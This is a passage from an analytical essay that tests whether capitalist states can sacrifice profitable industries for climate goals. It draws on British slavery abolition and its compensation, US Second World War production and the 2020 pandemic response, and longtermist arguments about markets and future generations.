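Roberts doubts that companies that have defeated modest carbon prices will accept higher ones. Yet in 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, even though tens of thousands of British subjects owned enslaved people and Britain was already the leading industrial capitalist country. If slavery still made money, abolition shows that a capitalist state can destroy profitable property on moral grounds. Otherwise, Parliament may only have abolished something that business no longer needed.

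### How Parliament ended slavery

British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). A small group of Quakers and Anglicans founded a committee against the trade in London in 1787. Most of their supporters could not vote, so they sent petitions. In Manchester more than a fifth of the population signed one, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*, and in 1792 petitions from across Britain carried about 400,000 names. Parliament rejected several motions to end the trade before banning it in 1807. By then enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, had defeated French, Spanish and British troops and founded Haiti.

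The ban applied only to British subjects, so the navy also tried to stop other countries' slave ships. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols used more than 14% of the fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Traders still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850, often by sailing under the flag of a country that did not let the British search its ships. The trade shrank sharply only when Brazil, the largest remaining market, began enforcing its own ban in 1850, after British warships had seized slave ships in its harbours. Cuba followed in 1867.

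Abolitionists had hoped that planters would treat enslaved people better once they could no longer buy replacements, but conditions did not improve. Enslaved people rebelled in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, in 1823. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands in Jamaica, led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, stopped work and demanded wages. Soldiers and militia crushed the revolt, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, notes that leaders of both revolts tried to limit violence and negotiate, and that this strengthened the campaign in Britain. Planters also burned down missionaries' chapels, which enraged British churchgoers.

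The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished many of the parliamentary seats that planters and their allies had been able to buy. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and formed the core of the abolitionist movement, were only about 6% of the adult population, but they had given the governing Whigs their margin of victory and demanded emancipation in return. In the 1833 session, Parliament received 4,603 petitions for abolition, with 1,209,355 signatures, and one against immediate abolition, with 391, according to the Monthly Repository's *On Public Opinion As Shown By Petitions To Parliament*.

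The Slavery Abolition Act of August 1833 emancipated more than 800,000 people and awarded their owners £20 million. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. Owners also won an "apprenticeship" system. From August 1834, most of the people the Act had supposedly freed had to keep working for their former owners. Field workers had to work up to 45 hours a week without pay, for up to six years. Many refused, and magistrates had them flogged or put on treadmills. After another campaign in Britain, the colonies ended the system on 1 August 1838, two years early.

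Abolishing British slavery took 51 years from the founding of the London committee. A climate campaign that began with the UN convention of 1992 and moved at the same speed would succeed in 2043, too late for the cuts that UNEP's paths require by 2035.

### Whether slavery still made money

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave an economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the West Indian plantations declined after the American Revolution and survived only because tariffs kept cheaper foreign sugar out of Britain. Manufacturers wanted free trade and came to see the planters' monopoly as a nuisance. He wrote that capitalists had first encouraged slavery and then helped to destroy it. On this account, abolition fits the structural-constraint argument quite well.

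The American historian Seymour Drescher used trade figures to test Williams's claim that the West Indies were losing importance before 1807. He found that their share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. In *Econocide* (1977), he concluded that public pressure had forced Parliament to act against the country's economic interests when British slavery was at the height of its potential.

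Most specialists now side with Drescher on this point. Burnard (2020) reviews the debate in *Slavery and Industrialization* and finds that Williams's claim that the plantations were declining has held up least well of his arguments. Plantations stayed highly profitable until at least 1807, and newly acquired Trinidad and British Guiana earned high profits for the first thirty years of the nineteenth century. Williams's separate argument that slavery helped Britain industrialise has found new supporters, but it does not explain why Britain abolished slavery.

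Some historians still defend a narrower version. In a 2012 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the economic historian Barbara Solow cited research by David Ryden showing that London warehouses were full of unsaleable sugar just before the 1807 ban and that planters were begging Parliament for help. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, replied that Ryden had given too little attention to how the war with Napoleon affected exports, and that in 1806–07 Britain supplied a larger share of the Atlantic market's sugar and coffee than ever before. Burnard accepts that a brief slump began in about 1805. The slump may have made some members of Parliament readier to vote for the ban, but investors do not normally abandon an industry for good because of a bad year or two.

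The economic explanation is more plausible for 1833, because the 1807 ban had cut off the plantations' supply of labour. UCL's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership* (2013), which traced the compensation payments, lists commercial doubts about slavery's future alongside the revolts and the mass campaign. But buyers still paid high prices for enslaved people, which they would not have done if they had expected no profit. Government commissioners valued the enslaved people at about £45 million, roughly an eighth of Britain's yearly income.

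Parliament therefore destroyed valuable property, but the rest of the economy did not depend on it. West Indian sugar was worth about 4% of national income in 1805–06. Cotton mills, coal mines and banks could prosper without British slavery, and the mills continued to spin cotton grown by enslaved Americans.

### What it cost to act alone

Kaufmann and Pape estimated what Britain lost by suppressing the slave trade from 1808 to 1867. They call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

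| Source of loss | Average yearly cost, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including goods supplied to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
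| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95%, and Kaufmann and Pape do not explain the difference beside their table. Only about 0.14% was government spending. Most of the rest was trade Britons would have done if they had kept buying and selling people, so the true loss depends on how much other business the merchants and sailors found instead. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease on the West African coast.

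Even half of that total would be a large sacrifice to sustain for sixty years. For comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2022 that keeping warming below 2°C would leave world output in 2050 1.3–2.7% lower than it would otherwise be, not counting the benefits of less warming.

The episode also counts against the rivalry premise, because Britain accepted losses that its rivals avoided. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Carbon leakage is mild compared with this shift in production. The patrols also led to war scares with the United States and Spain and damaged relations with France. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that foreign opposition may have strengthened British resolve by making the campaign a matter of national pride. Britain could sustain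 the campaign partly because it had the world's strongest navy and, after 1815, no enemy that threatened its survival.

Kaufmann and Pape also doubt that concern for foreigners was the main motive for abolition. Many Dissenters saw slavery, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, and believed God would punish England for it. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that a country is most likely to accept high costs for the benefit of outsiders when the policy is part of a programme of domestic reform. Climate campaigners who stress clean air and cheap electricity similarly try to link climate policy to improvements at home.

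British consumers' willingness to pay had limits too. High duties on slave-grown sugar cost them more than £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Parliament then began to equalise the duties in the name of free trade, and Britons bought more sugar from Cuba and Brazil, where enslaved people still grew it.

### Why American abolition came through war

Slavery was a far larger part of the American economy than of the British one. In *The New Abolitionism* (The Nation, 2014), the journalist Chris Hayes reports that enslaved people made up about 16% of household wealth in the United States in 1860 and nearly half of wealth in the South. At an average price of $750, four million enslaved people were valued at $3 billion, or roughly 70% of the country's yearly income, compared with an eighth in Britain.

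The total value of enslaved Americans had grown about tenfold since 1805, mostly because of cotton. As it grew, Southern politicians began to call slavery a positive good instead of a necessary evil. Caribbean planters had depended on British soldiers to put down revolts and had few votes left in Parliament after 1832, whereas American slaveholders controlled their own state governments and militias and held many seats in the Senate. When Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 after promising to stop the spread of slavery, eleven Southern states left the Union.

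Compensating American slave owners might have cost less than the Civil War, but the owners would not sell. Early in the war Lincoln offered to pay for emancipation in Delaware, a loyal state with fewer than 1,800 enslaved people, and its legislators refused. Congress did pay owners in Washington, D.C., up to $300 for each person freed in 1862. More than 600,000 soldiers died before the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865. By then, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people had escaped to Union lines, and nearly 180,000 Black men had served in the Union army.

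A largely capitalist country thus wiped out about a sixth of its household wealth, almost entirely without compensation. This is hard to reconcile with any claim that a capitalist country cannot do such a thing. It is also a warning about what owners may do when most of their wealth is at stake and they have a government of their own.

### How closely fossil fuels resemble slavery

Hayes used these figures to argue that the climate movement is asking for something only abolitionists have achieved. He estimated that the wealth held in enslaved people in 1860 was worth $10 trillion in today's terms, and that owners of fossil fuels would have to give up at least as much. He stressed that he was comparing the economics, not the morality. History News Network reports that Naomi Klein has drawn the same parallel. Jacobin's *A Second Civil War* (2014) welcomed Hayes's call for a "movement of dispossession".

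The two sums are less alike than they look, because Hayes scaled the first to the American economy while the second belongs to owners all over the world. In 2014 the world's households had about $263 trillion, so $10 trillion was about 4% of their wealth, not 16%. For the world as a whole, writing off fossil fuels therefore looks more like British abolition than American, though for Saudi Arabia or a state such as Wyoming it looks more like the problem the South faced.

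Unlike enslaved people, many victims of climate change are not yet born, so they cannot speak or act for themselves. Enslaved people could strike, escape or rebel, and could testify, as Olaudah Equiano did in his best-selling autobiography of 1789. Responsibility for climate change is also harder to assign. A planter held particular people captive, whereas a coal company's emissions mix with those of everyone who drives a car or heats a house.

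Slave-grown sugar was easier for consumers to give up than fossil fuels are. Several hundred thousand Britons boycotted it in the early 1790s, which meant drinking their tea unsweetened. Fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and many of the people who would have to support a ban need petrol to get to work.

The comparison is most mixed on substitutes. Abolition left the land, the mills and the demand for sugar in place, so planters could hire workers for wages. When many freed people chose to farm for themselves, planters brought in more than 400,000 indentured labourers from India over the following decades. Cement makers and airlines have no substitute so readily available. But solar power has fallen in price and is now often cheaper than coal power, an advantage abolitionists never had, because sugar grown by free workers stayed more expensive than slave-grown sugar.

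Hayes pointed to another difference that favours the climate movement. A slave owner needed little new capital to go on profiting from people he already held, but oil companies have to keep spending billions on new wells. Investors can therefore weaken the industry by refusing to finance it. They have less influence over state oil companies, which can often pay for new wells out of their own revenue.

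### Paying owners to stop

The £20 million that Parliament paid in 1833 was about 40% of that year's government spending, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020), and about 5% of national income, according to The Conversation's *Tory MP's historic family links to slavery raise questions about Britain's position* (2023). The payment covered about 44% of the commissioners' valuation. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in 1974 that apprenticeship was worth nearly as much to the owners as the cash, so enslaved people paid for about half of their own emancipation.

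Germany has used the same method on a much smaller scale. A 2020 law requires the country to end all coal power by 2038. The government promised €2.6 billion to the company RWE and up to €1.75 billion to LEAG for closing plants that burn lignite, a soft and especially dirty coal. Together this was about 1% of federal spending in 2020. Owners of hard coal plants bid in auctions, and those that asked for the least money per unit of emissions saved generally won. The maximum payment fell over time, and owners who waited too long would have to close without payment. In the first auction, the owners of eleven plants agreed to stop selling coal power in return for a total of €317 million. One of the plants, Moorburg in Hamburg, had been running for only about six years.

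Critics objected that rising carbon prices would have closed many of the lignite plants anyway. If a carbon price first halved a plant's expected earnings, the government could then buy it out for half as much. Compensation can also encourage bad investments, because an owner who expects the government to replace all lost profits has no reason to avoid building a plant that will soon have to close.

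*Exit Incentives for Carbon Emissive Firms* (2025) examines such payments with a mathematical model. Firms in the model earn profits and bear none of the damage from their emissions, so they never close voluntarily. To make a single firm leave, the regulator has to pay it the value of all its future profits:

payment = π*X* / (ρ − μ)

Here *X* is the firm's yearly output, π its profit per unit, μ the growth rate of output and ρ the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value. The regulator treats compensation as a cost, so closing the firm costs twice its profits, once in lost production and once in compensation. The regulator therefore waits until emissions do more damage before closing it. The table gives the results if one company produced all the world's oil.

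| Discount rate | Expected wait if the regulator simply orders closure | Expected wait if it pays | Expected payment, in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.5 years | 20 years | $159 trillion |
| 10% | 5 years | 19 years | $10 trillion |

The sums are far too high, because the calculation treats the whole oil price of $50 a barrel as profit and leaves out electric cars, which might replace oil. The delay is the more useful result, but it depends on the regulator being able to close the firm without paying. The British government could not abolish slavery without paying owners in 1833, because they and their allies still had many votes in the House of Lords. When a plan without payment would be defeated, paying owners can bring closure forward.

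The model also shows why countries wait for each other. If the United States and Saudi Arabia each pay their own oil industry to close, either Saudi Arabia stops producing oil after about 10 years and the United States after 63, or the United States stops after 17 and Saudi Arabia after 72. Each would rather stop second, because it keeps its oil profits for longer while the other's closure reduces the damage it suffers. Britain went first when it abolished its slave trade in 1807, and it lost much of the sugar market to countries that did not follow.

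The moral objection to paying slave owners is that nobody can rightfully own a person, so the owners had lost nothing that was theirs. The American Anti-Slavery Society declared in 1833 that any compensation should go to the enslaved. The historian Manjapra makes the same complaint about Britain, where all the compensation went to the owners. In 2015, the government redeemed the debt that included the loan that funded the compensation. IBW21's *British Treasury's tweet shows slavery still misunderstood* describes how furious descendants of enslaved people were to learn that their taxes had helped to repay it.

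The objection is weaker for coal plants. Their owners built them legally, often with government encouragement, to supply electricity people needed. But companies that kept investing after the dangers were well known have a poor claim to full compensation, especially if they lobbied against policies that would have protected their victims. Workers and mining towns have a better claim. Germany set aside up to €40 billion for its coal regions, about nine times what it promised the lignite companies, and gives older coal workers who lose their jobs an allowance until they can retire. The coal exit law provides no payment for people harmed by the plants' emissions.

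## Wartime production and the pandemic response

The campaign against British slavery took half a century, but governments have moved much faster in emergencies. The United States raised military spending from under 2% of its output in 1940 to well over a third in 1943. In spring 2020, most governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks.

### Why manufacturers held back in 1940

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. In June, Congress voted $400 million for the first 4,000. Seven weeks later, the Secretary of War testified that the government had signed contracts for only 33 (Allen 1944, *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*, an official history). *Time* reported that summer that U.S. Steel and Boeing were said to be postponing urgently needed plants.

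Manufacturers feared owning factories that nobody would need once the fighting stopped. Many suppliers had lost heavily when the army abruptly cancelled its orders after the First World War. Time's *War Front State of Rearmament* describes how the directors of the car maker Packard at first shelved an order for Rolls-Royce aircraft engines, which would have required $30 million of new equipment.

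Tax rules added to the risk. Suppose a factory cost $10 million, earned $3 million a year for five years and was then worthless. The owner would make $5 million before tax. If profits were taxed at 50% and the owner could deduct only 5% of the factory's cost each year, the owner would pay $6.25 million in tax and lose $1.25 million. If the owner could deduct 20% a year, the tax would fall to $2.5 million, leaving a profit of $2.5 million. The old rules let the owner deduct the remaining cost after abandoning the factory, but by then the company might have little profit to deduct it from.

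Business and Roosevelt's defence commission both wanted the 20% allowance. One commissioner warned in July that makers of light armour plate would not start work until the government settled the question. Roosevelt insisted on tying the allowance to a new tax on excess profits, and the law did not pass until October. The law also suspended older limits on the profits of aircraft and ship builders.

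The delay is strong evidence for the profit premise, since even the fall of France did not persuade companies to risk a large loss. It also fits Block's theory of business confidence, because firms held back without needing to coordinate. But Allen also blames the government and the public. Many Americans opposed rearming, and officials had not decided how much civilians would have to give up, so companies had good reason to doubt that the orders would last.

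### Public factories under private managers

Better tax terms did not produce enough factories. In *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*, a paper for a progressive American think tank, Bossie and Mason (2020) report that the allowance covered $6.5 billion of investment, mostly in safe projects with a clear peacetime use. Companies would probably have built many of these anyway. The government then offered to repay firms over five years for plants they financed themselves, but banks still thought the loans too risky.

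The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, had much more success. From August 1940 it paid for factories, kept ownership of them and leased them to private companies. Wright Aeronautical, for example, needed a new plant to fill an order for 12,000 aircraft engines. A loan might have ruined the company if the orders stopped, and if they continued, Wright would have repaid the loan with government money and kept the factory. The corporation instead built the plant and rented it to Wright for a dollar a year.

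*WWII and the industrialisation of the American South* (Jaworski, 2017) puts American investment in war plants and equipment at $26 billion. The Defense Plant Corporation financed about a third of it, and the army and navy paid for much of the rest. The government's share was highest in the least familiar industries. Steel companies financed most of their own investment, while the government owned most of the new aircraft factories. The government also built almost the whole synthetic rubber industry, after Japan captured the source of 97% of America's rubber. The corporation spent $700 million on 51 synthetic rubber plants, and by 1945 their industry's output was more than 30 times its 1941 level.

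Sometimes the corporation only had to offer a guarantee. Small makers of lathes and drills remembered the cancelled orders of 1918, so it promised to buy any machines they could not sell. It backed nearly $2 billion of orders but had to store only $23 million worth of machines, most of which it later sold. Like a fixed-price contract for a solar farm, the guarantee made investment safer without necessarily costing much.

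Many military contracts also guaranteed a margin. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repaid a company's costs and added a fee agreed in advance, which did not increase if the company spent more. For example, a company that expected to spend $100 million and had a fee of $5 million would receive $125 million if its costs rose to $120 million.

Congress took back part of the wartime profits. The top rate of the excess profits tax, which applied to profits above a normal level, reached 95% in 1944. Officials could also reopen contracts and reclaim money they judged excessive. *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010) describes how the navy summoned James Lincoln, the owner of a welding equipment company whose sales had boomed, to discuss his earnings in 1943. Lincoln objected to the whole proceeding.

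The evidence for the investment premise is mixed. Private owners refused to build factories, but they could not stop the government from building them. The government still needed companies to run most of the plants, and it got their cooperation by taking on nearly all the risk.

### How officials redirected production

The historian Christopher Tassava explains that car makers resisted war work because a company that gave up civilian sales would lose customers to rivals that did not. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government removed this problem by ordering every company to stop making civilian cars at the same time. Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct industry, and the last civilian cars left the factories in February.

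Ford started work in 1941 on a huge bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, which the Defense Plant Corporation came to own. The factory completed only 56 bombers by the end of 1942, but at its peak in 1944 it made more than 400 a month.

The table shows how quickly the economy changed. The military spending figures are for budget years, which ended in June, and the aircraft index comes from Tassava.

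| Year | Military spending as a share of GDP | Aircraft output (1939 = 100) | Passenger cars made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7% | 245 | 3.7 million |
| 1941 | 5.6% | 630 | 3.8 million |
| 1942 | 17.8% | 1,706 | 223,000 |
| 1943 | 37.0% | 2,842 | 139 |
| 1944 | 37.9% | 2,805 | 610 |
| 1945 | 37.5% | – | 70,000 |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending* (2020) uses a broader measure and puts military spending above 40% of GDP in both 1943 and 1944.

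Factories could not always get scarce metals just by paying for them. At first officials gave urgent orders a priority rating, but soon so many orders had the top rating that it no longer guaranteed delivery. In late 1942 the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, under which officials estimated the coming supply of steel, copper and aluminium. They gave the army, the navy and other agencies a share each, which the agencies divided among their contractors.

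Workers had more money to spend and fewer things to buy, which would normally have pushed prices up sharply. The Office of Price Administration therefore froze most prices at their March 1942 level. Shoppers needed ration stamps as well as money to buy sugar, meat and petrol, although petrol was rationed mainly to save rubber tyres. Inflation averaged 3.5% a year under the strictest controls, then jumped to an annual rate of 28% in the six months after they ended, so the controls had postponed some price rises.

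Civilians gave up less than one might expect from the military figures, because the United States had many idle workers and factories. Unemployment fell from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944. New Politics' *The Planning and Politics of Transformation* reports that non-war output fell by only about 9% over the same period. An economy already near full employment would have to move more workers out of other jobs to mobilize on that scale.

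The speed of conversion is strong evidence against the claim that capitalist states cannot redirect an economy in the time left, but weaker evidence that capitalism itself can do so. Although owners kept their companies, officials decided what many companies made, where their steel went and what they could charge. On Venkatesh's definition, the United States was much less capitalist in 1943 than in 1940, and perhaps not predominantly capitalist at all. However, the change did not require a revolution, and the government returned most of those decisions to private owners soon after the war.

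### Who deserves the credit

Mark Wilson, a historian at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, disputes the popular view that free enterprise won the war of production. In his 2016 book *Destructive Creation*, he calls business and government "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". He found that companies ran an aggressive publicity campaign about their own contribution while dismissing the state's, according to UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017). Some executives opposed public factories on principle. General Motors chairman Alfred Sloan feared that the government would keep running them in peacetime, and wondered whether preventing this was as essential as winning the war.

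Reviewers of Wilson's *Destructive Creation* disagree about how far he proves his case. Jaworski (2017) stresses Wilson's evidence that the government was a demanding customer that put inspectors and auditors inside factories. Duncan (2017) notes that business leaders headed several wartime agencies, that large firms dominated the main contracts, and that General Motors and Du Pont found ways to reduce their excess profits tax.

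The evidence suggests that the state and private companies divided the work, and that neither deserves most of the credit. The state provided most of the capital and bore the risk, while companies provided engineers and managers experienced in mass production. Ford could not have justified Willow Run to its shareholders as a private investment, and the Defense Plant Corporation lacked the expertise to run an assembly line.

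### What governments did in 2020

The pandemic response mostly required people to produce and travel less. Le Quéré and colleagues estimated at the time that the world's daily CO2 emissions in early April 2020 were about 17% below their 2019 average. For the whole year, fossil emissions fell by about 5%, the largest drop in tonnes on record. In 2021 they returned to roughly their 2019 level.

UNEP's strictest path requires emissions to fall slightly more each year for a decade than they did in 2020. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, so emissions per unit of output fell by only about 2%, less than they did in 2025. People drove and flew less, but they kept the same cars, aircraft and power stations, and used them again when the restrictions ended. The episode is strong evidence against cutting emissions through general austerity, but weaker evidence against degrowth, whose supporters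 want to shrink particular industries permanently and build cleaner ones.

By autumn 2021, the International Monetary Fund had counted nearly $17 trillion of government support during the pandemic, roughly $11 trillion of it extra spending or forgone taxes and the rest mostly loans and guarantees. The $11 trillion is about five times what the world will invest in clean energy this year. Much of the $11 trillion replaced lost wages and sales, and governments could borrow unusually cheaply in 2020. Still, the pandemic response makes it hard to argue that rich capitalist states could not find the money for climate policy.

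Governments used their purchasing power to speed up invention during the pandemic. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that Pfizer and the German company BioNTech were still testing. Pfizer would receive the money only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered the doses. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development as well as an advance order. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The US government had backed several candidates because it expected some to fail. It promised up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine from Sanofi and GSK that came too late to be of much use.

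Advance orders could similarly help the first makers of clean cement, or companies that remove CO2 from the air. Vaccines were an easier case because governments only had to buy something new, without closing a competing older industry.

### Why the virus and not the climate

Malm (2020), in *Corona, Climate, Chronic Emergency*, asks why rich states acted so forcefully against the virus after decades of resisting far milder measures against warming. He points out that China's emissions fell by a quarter in one month, while governments had dismissed campaigners who asked for cuts of 5% or 10% a year. He rejects the explanation that the virus was better understood. Governments acted while scientists still disagreed about how it spread, whereas the basic science of warming had been settled for decades.

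One of Malm's answers is that the virus arrived too suddenly for businesses to organise. Airlines and cruise companies had good reason to oppose travel bans but only weeks to prepare, while fossil fuel companies have had more than thirty years. This is what we would expect if the power premise were true. Owners also expected the restrictions to be temporary, and governments helped many businesses survive. Germany, for example, put together a €9 billion rescue for the airline Lufthansa. Malm accepts that climate policy requires more, because fossil fuel companies would have to close permanently.

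He gives particular weight to who died first. In late March 2020, eight of the ten countries with the most recorded deaths were among the ten largest emitters of CO2 since 1751. He imagines the virus killing thousands of people in Iraq, Haiti and Mozambique while London and New York had only a few hundred patients, and suspects that rich governments would have sent aid and carried on as usual. The distribution of vaccines makes this plausible. By the end of 2020, rich countries with about 14% of the world's people had reserved roughly half the doses manufacturers had promised.

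But governments of poorer countries also acted out of fear for their own citizens. India ordered more than 1.3 billion people to stay at home in March 2020, when it had recorded only about ten Covid deaths. And deaths in rich countries do not always bring a strong response. Malm himself cites the 2003 heatwave, which killed an estimated 30,000 people in Europe, many of them elderly.

The time between action and benefit may explain the difference better than the number of visible deaths. A lockdown could reduce deaths within weeks in the country that imposed it, but if France had stopped burning all fossil fuels after the 2003 heatwave, the following summers would have been just as hot. Malm also notes that Kenyans would gain at least as much as Germans from deep cuts in German emissions. Of these explanations, only the one about lobbying depends much on private ownership. A socialist government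 that answered to its own citizens would also find it easier to fight a virus than to prevent warming decades later and mostly elsewhere.

Malm adds that the two cases differ less than they seem to. Scientists had warned for years that viruses would pass from wild animals to people, and governments had done almost nothing about the causes. They acted only once the outbreak was killing their citizens, much as the United States converted its car industry to war production only after Pearl Harbor. Waiting for the emergency is a worse strategy for climate change, because the CO2 already in the air will keep the planet warm for centuries.

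### What a climate mobilisation could borrow from war

In a 2013 paper in *Energy Policy*, Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf, then at the University of New South Wales, drew on several countries' experience in the Second World War to plan for a future in which a sudden climate disaster persuades governments to act. Grist's *What would wartime mobilization to fight climate change look like* welcomed their attention to the powers and institutions that governments would need, which researchers had neglected in favour of technology.

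Delina and Diesendorf found the most useful wartime lessons in finance and labour. They consider direct taxation and public borrowing suitable for funding new energy systems, according to Masaryk University's *War mobilisation against climate change*. According to Tassava, the number of Americans who owed federal tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to 43 million by the end of the war. Taxes covered about 45% of the war's cost, and bonds and other borrowing covered the rest. Governments also trained millions of people for unfamiliar jobs, as they would have to train electricians and heat pump installers now.

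Political support is harder to copy. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Laurence Delina* quotes Diesendorf as saying that the public almost always supports a defensive war, but that such support seems unlikely for climate action where powerful interests profit from emissions. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, is similarly optimistic about what an economy can produce but thinks the unique consensus of wartime limits the model's practical use. That consensus took time to form. Allen describes a divided American public before Pearl Harbor, and Seth Klein, in *Excerpt from A Good War*, writes that Canada's leaders had to rally people who did not yet understand the threat. Leaders can therefore build support, but the attack on Pearl Harbor built much more of it than Roosevelt's speeches had.

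War production also had a simpler aim. Duncan objects to Wilson's suggestion that the war offers lessons for climate policy, because wartime officials could put weapons first, while a peacetime economy has to satisfy many conflicting wants. That difference matters less for electricity, where a government could order wind farms and power lines much as it ordered aircraft, than for farming and home heating, where millions of people would have to make different changes.

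The most serious limitation Delina and Diesendorf identify is the lack of democratic control. The American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, into camps, and it seized companies to break strikes. Voters kept some control, since elections went ahead and the Republicans gained seats in 1942. People also expected the emergency to end with victory, whereas a climate mobilisation might last thirty years and would have no surrender to mark its end. Legislatures could require emergency powers to expire unless renewed by a vote every year or two, but investors would know that any of those votes might end the policy.

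A government may not need such sweeping powers. The IEA estimated in 2023 that reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would require about $4.5 trillion a year of clean energy investment by the early 2030s. The world now invests roughly half of that, and the shortfall is about 2% of world output. During the Second World War, the United States increased its military spending by the equivalent of 36% of GDP in four years. Building factories, training workers and issuing permits would still take time, and poor countries would need help with the money, but rich capitalist states clearly could redirect that much of their economies.

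Neither wartime production nor the pandemic response shows that governments are willing to act at the expense of fossil fuel owners. In both emergencies, governments mostly paid businesses for what they asked of them and promised that the disruption would end. General Motors gave up its civilian customers in 1942, but in the autumn of 1945 it resumed selling cars to people who had saved their wages and waited more than three years to buy one. If governments phased out coal, mine owners would have no such market to return to.

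## Whether the argument extends to other catastrophic risks

Venkatesh argues that capitalism makes societies worse at dealing with existential risks, for much the same reasons that it makes them burn too much coal. Philosophers use the term for the danger of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Societies can only deal with such risks in advance. The United States mobilised after Pearl Harbor, and most governments acted against Covid once people had begun to die, but nobody could respond that way to a catastrophe that killed everyone.

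### How markets treat people who are not yet born

Venkatesh starts with the number of people an economic system will affect. He cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that about 100 trillion people are yet to be born, roughly 10,000 times as many as are alive today. They consider this estimate conservative, although researchers who extrapolate from falling birth rates expect far fewer. Greaves and MacAskill are longtermists, who hold that the best way to help others is to improve the very distant future, but Venkatesh assumes only that an economic system's distant effects matter to some extent.

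People who are not yet born cannot buy anything, so firms have no financial reason to serve them or avoid harming them. The philosopher John Broome described a partial exception. A forester who plants trees that take centuries to mature can sell the young forest to someone who will later resell it. Each buyer pays more for the kind of tree that later buyers will want, so the tastes of people centuries from now affect what the forester plants. Venkatesh replies that a revolution, a conquest or a change in people's values could break the chain of sales. If each decade brought a 5% chance of this, a little over a third of such chains would last 200 years, and fewer than one in a hundred would last a thousand. A stable climate is a public good that nobody can sell, so it has no such chain.

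Human survival is a public good too. Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a technology that would make extinction less likely. If Alphabet had a million shareholders, they would make up about one in 8,000 living people. A company that considered only their interests would ignore nearly all the benefit to people alive today and all the benefit to future generations. It would also ignore most of the harm from a profitable product that made extinction more likely.

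Venkatesh adds that investors give too little weight to distant benefits, even those they would receive themselves. An investor will not accept less than the market pays elsewhere, and long-term US government debt, one of the safest investments, has returned an average of 1.7% a year after inflation. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government reduced the weight of future people's welfare by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. The table shows the later benefit needed to match $20 today at each rate.

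| Delay | At 1.7% a year | At 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | $108 | $22 |
| 500 years | $92,000 | $33 |
| 1,000 years | $419 million | $54 |

Venkatesh expects investors' discount rate to stay higher than society's because a revolution could wipe out investors' assets while leaving society intact, whereas extinction would end both. Managers may be even more short-sighted, since they can retire before a project pays off.

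This comparison exaggerates the problem, however. Economists often set the discount rate with a formula that *Ethics of the Far Future* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of Venkatesh's argument, also uses:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here δ is the reduction for delay itself, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.6%, *r* is 1.7%. A planner who cared almost equally about every generation could therefore use the same rate as investors, because richer descendants would need the money less. But this reasoning doesn't extend to survival, because future people's wealth is no reason to care less about whether they exist.

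### Less capitalism or a different system

Venkatesh's weaker conclusion is that concern for future people is a reason to make economies less capitalist. Governments could tax dangerous activities, subsidise research into preventing catastrophes, or run such programmes themselves. They could also take over especially dangerous industries, such as arms, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). Private owners could still make most decisions about production. Few economists would object in principle to taxing or regulating serious externalities, though most would call this correcting a market failure rather than opposing capitalism.

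His stronger conclusion is that another system should replace capitalism as the predominant one. This requires two further claims, that owners would defeat adequate reforms and that a successor would do better. For the first, he notes that reforms owners opposed have usually had living supporters, such as unions and voters, while future people cannot strike, demonstrate or vote. For the second, he points to state education and to governments' long-term funding of research. He also thinks democracy leaves more room for altruism than competition does, because a citizen risks very little by voting for future people's interests, while a firm that gives up profit for them may lose its business.

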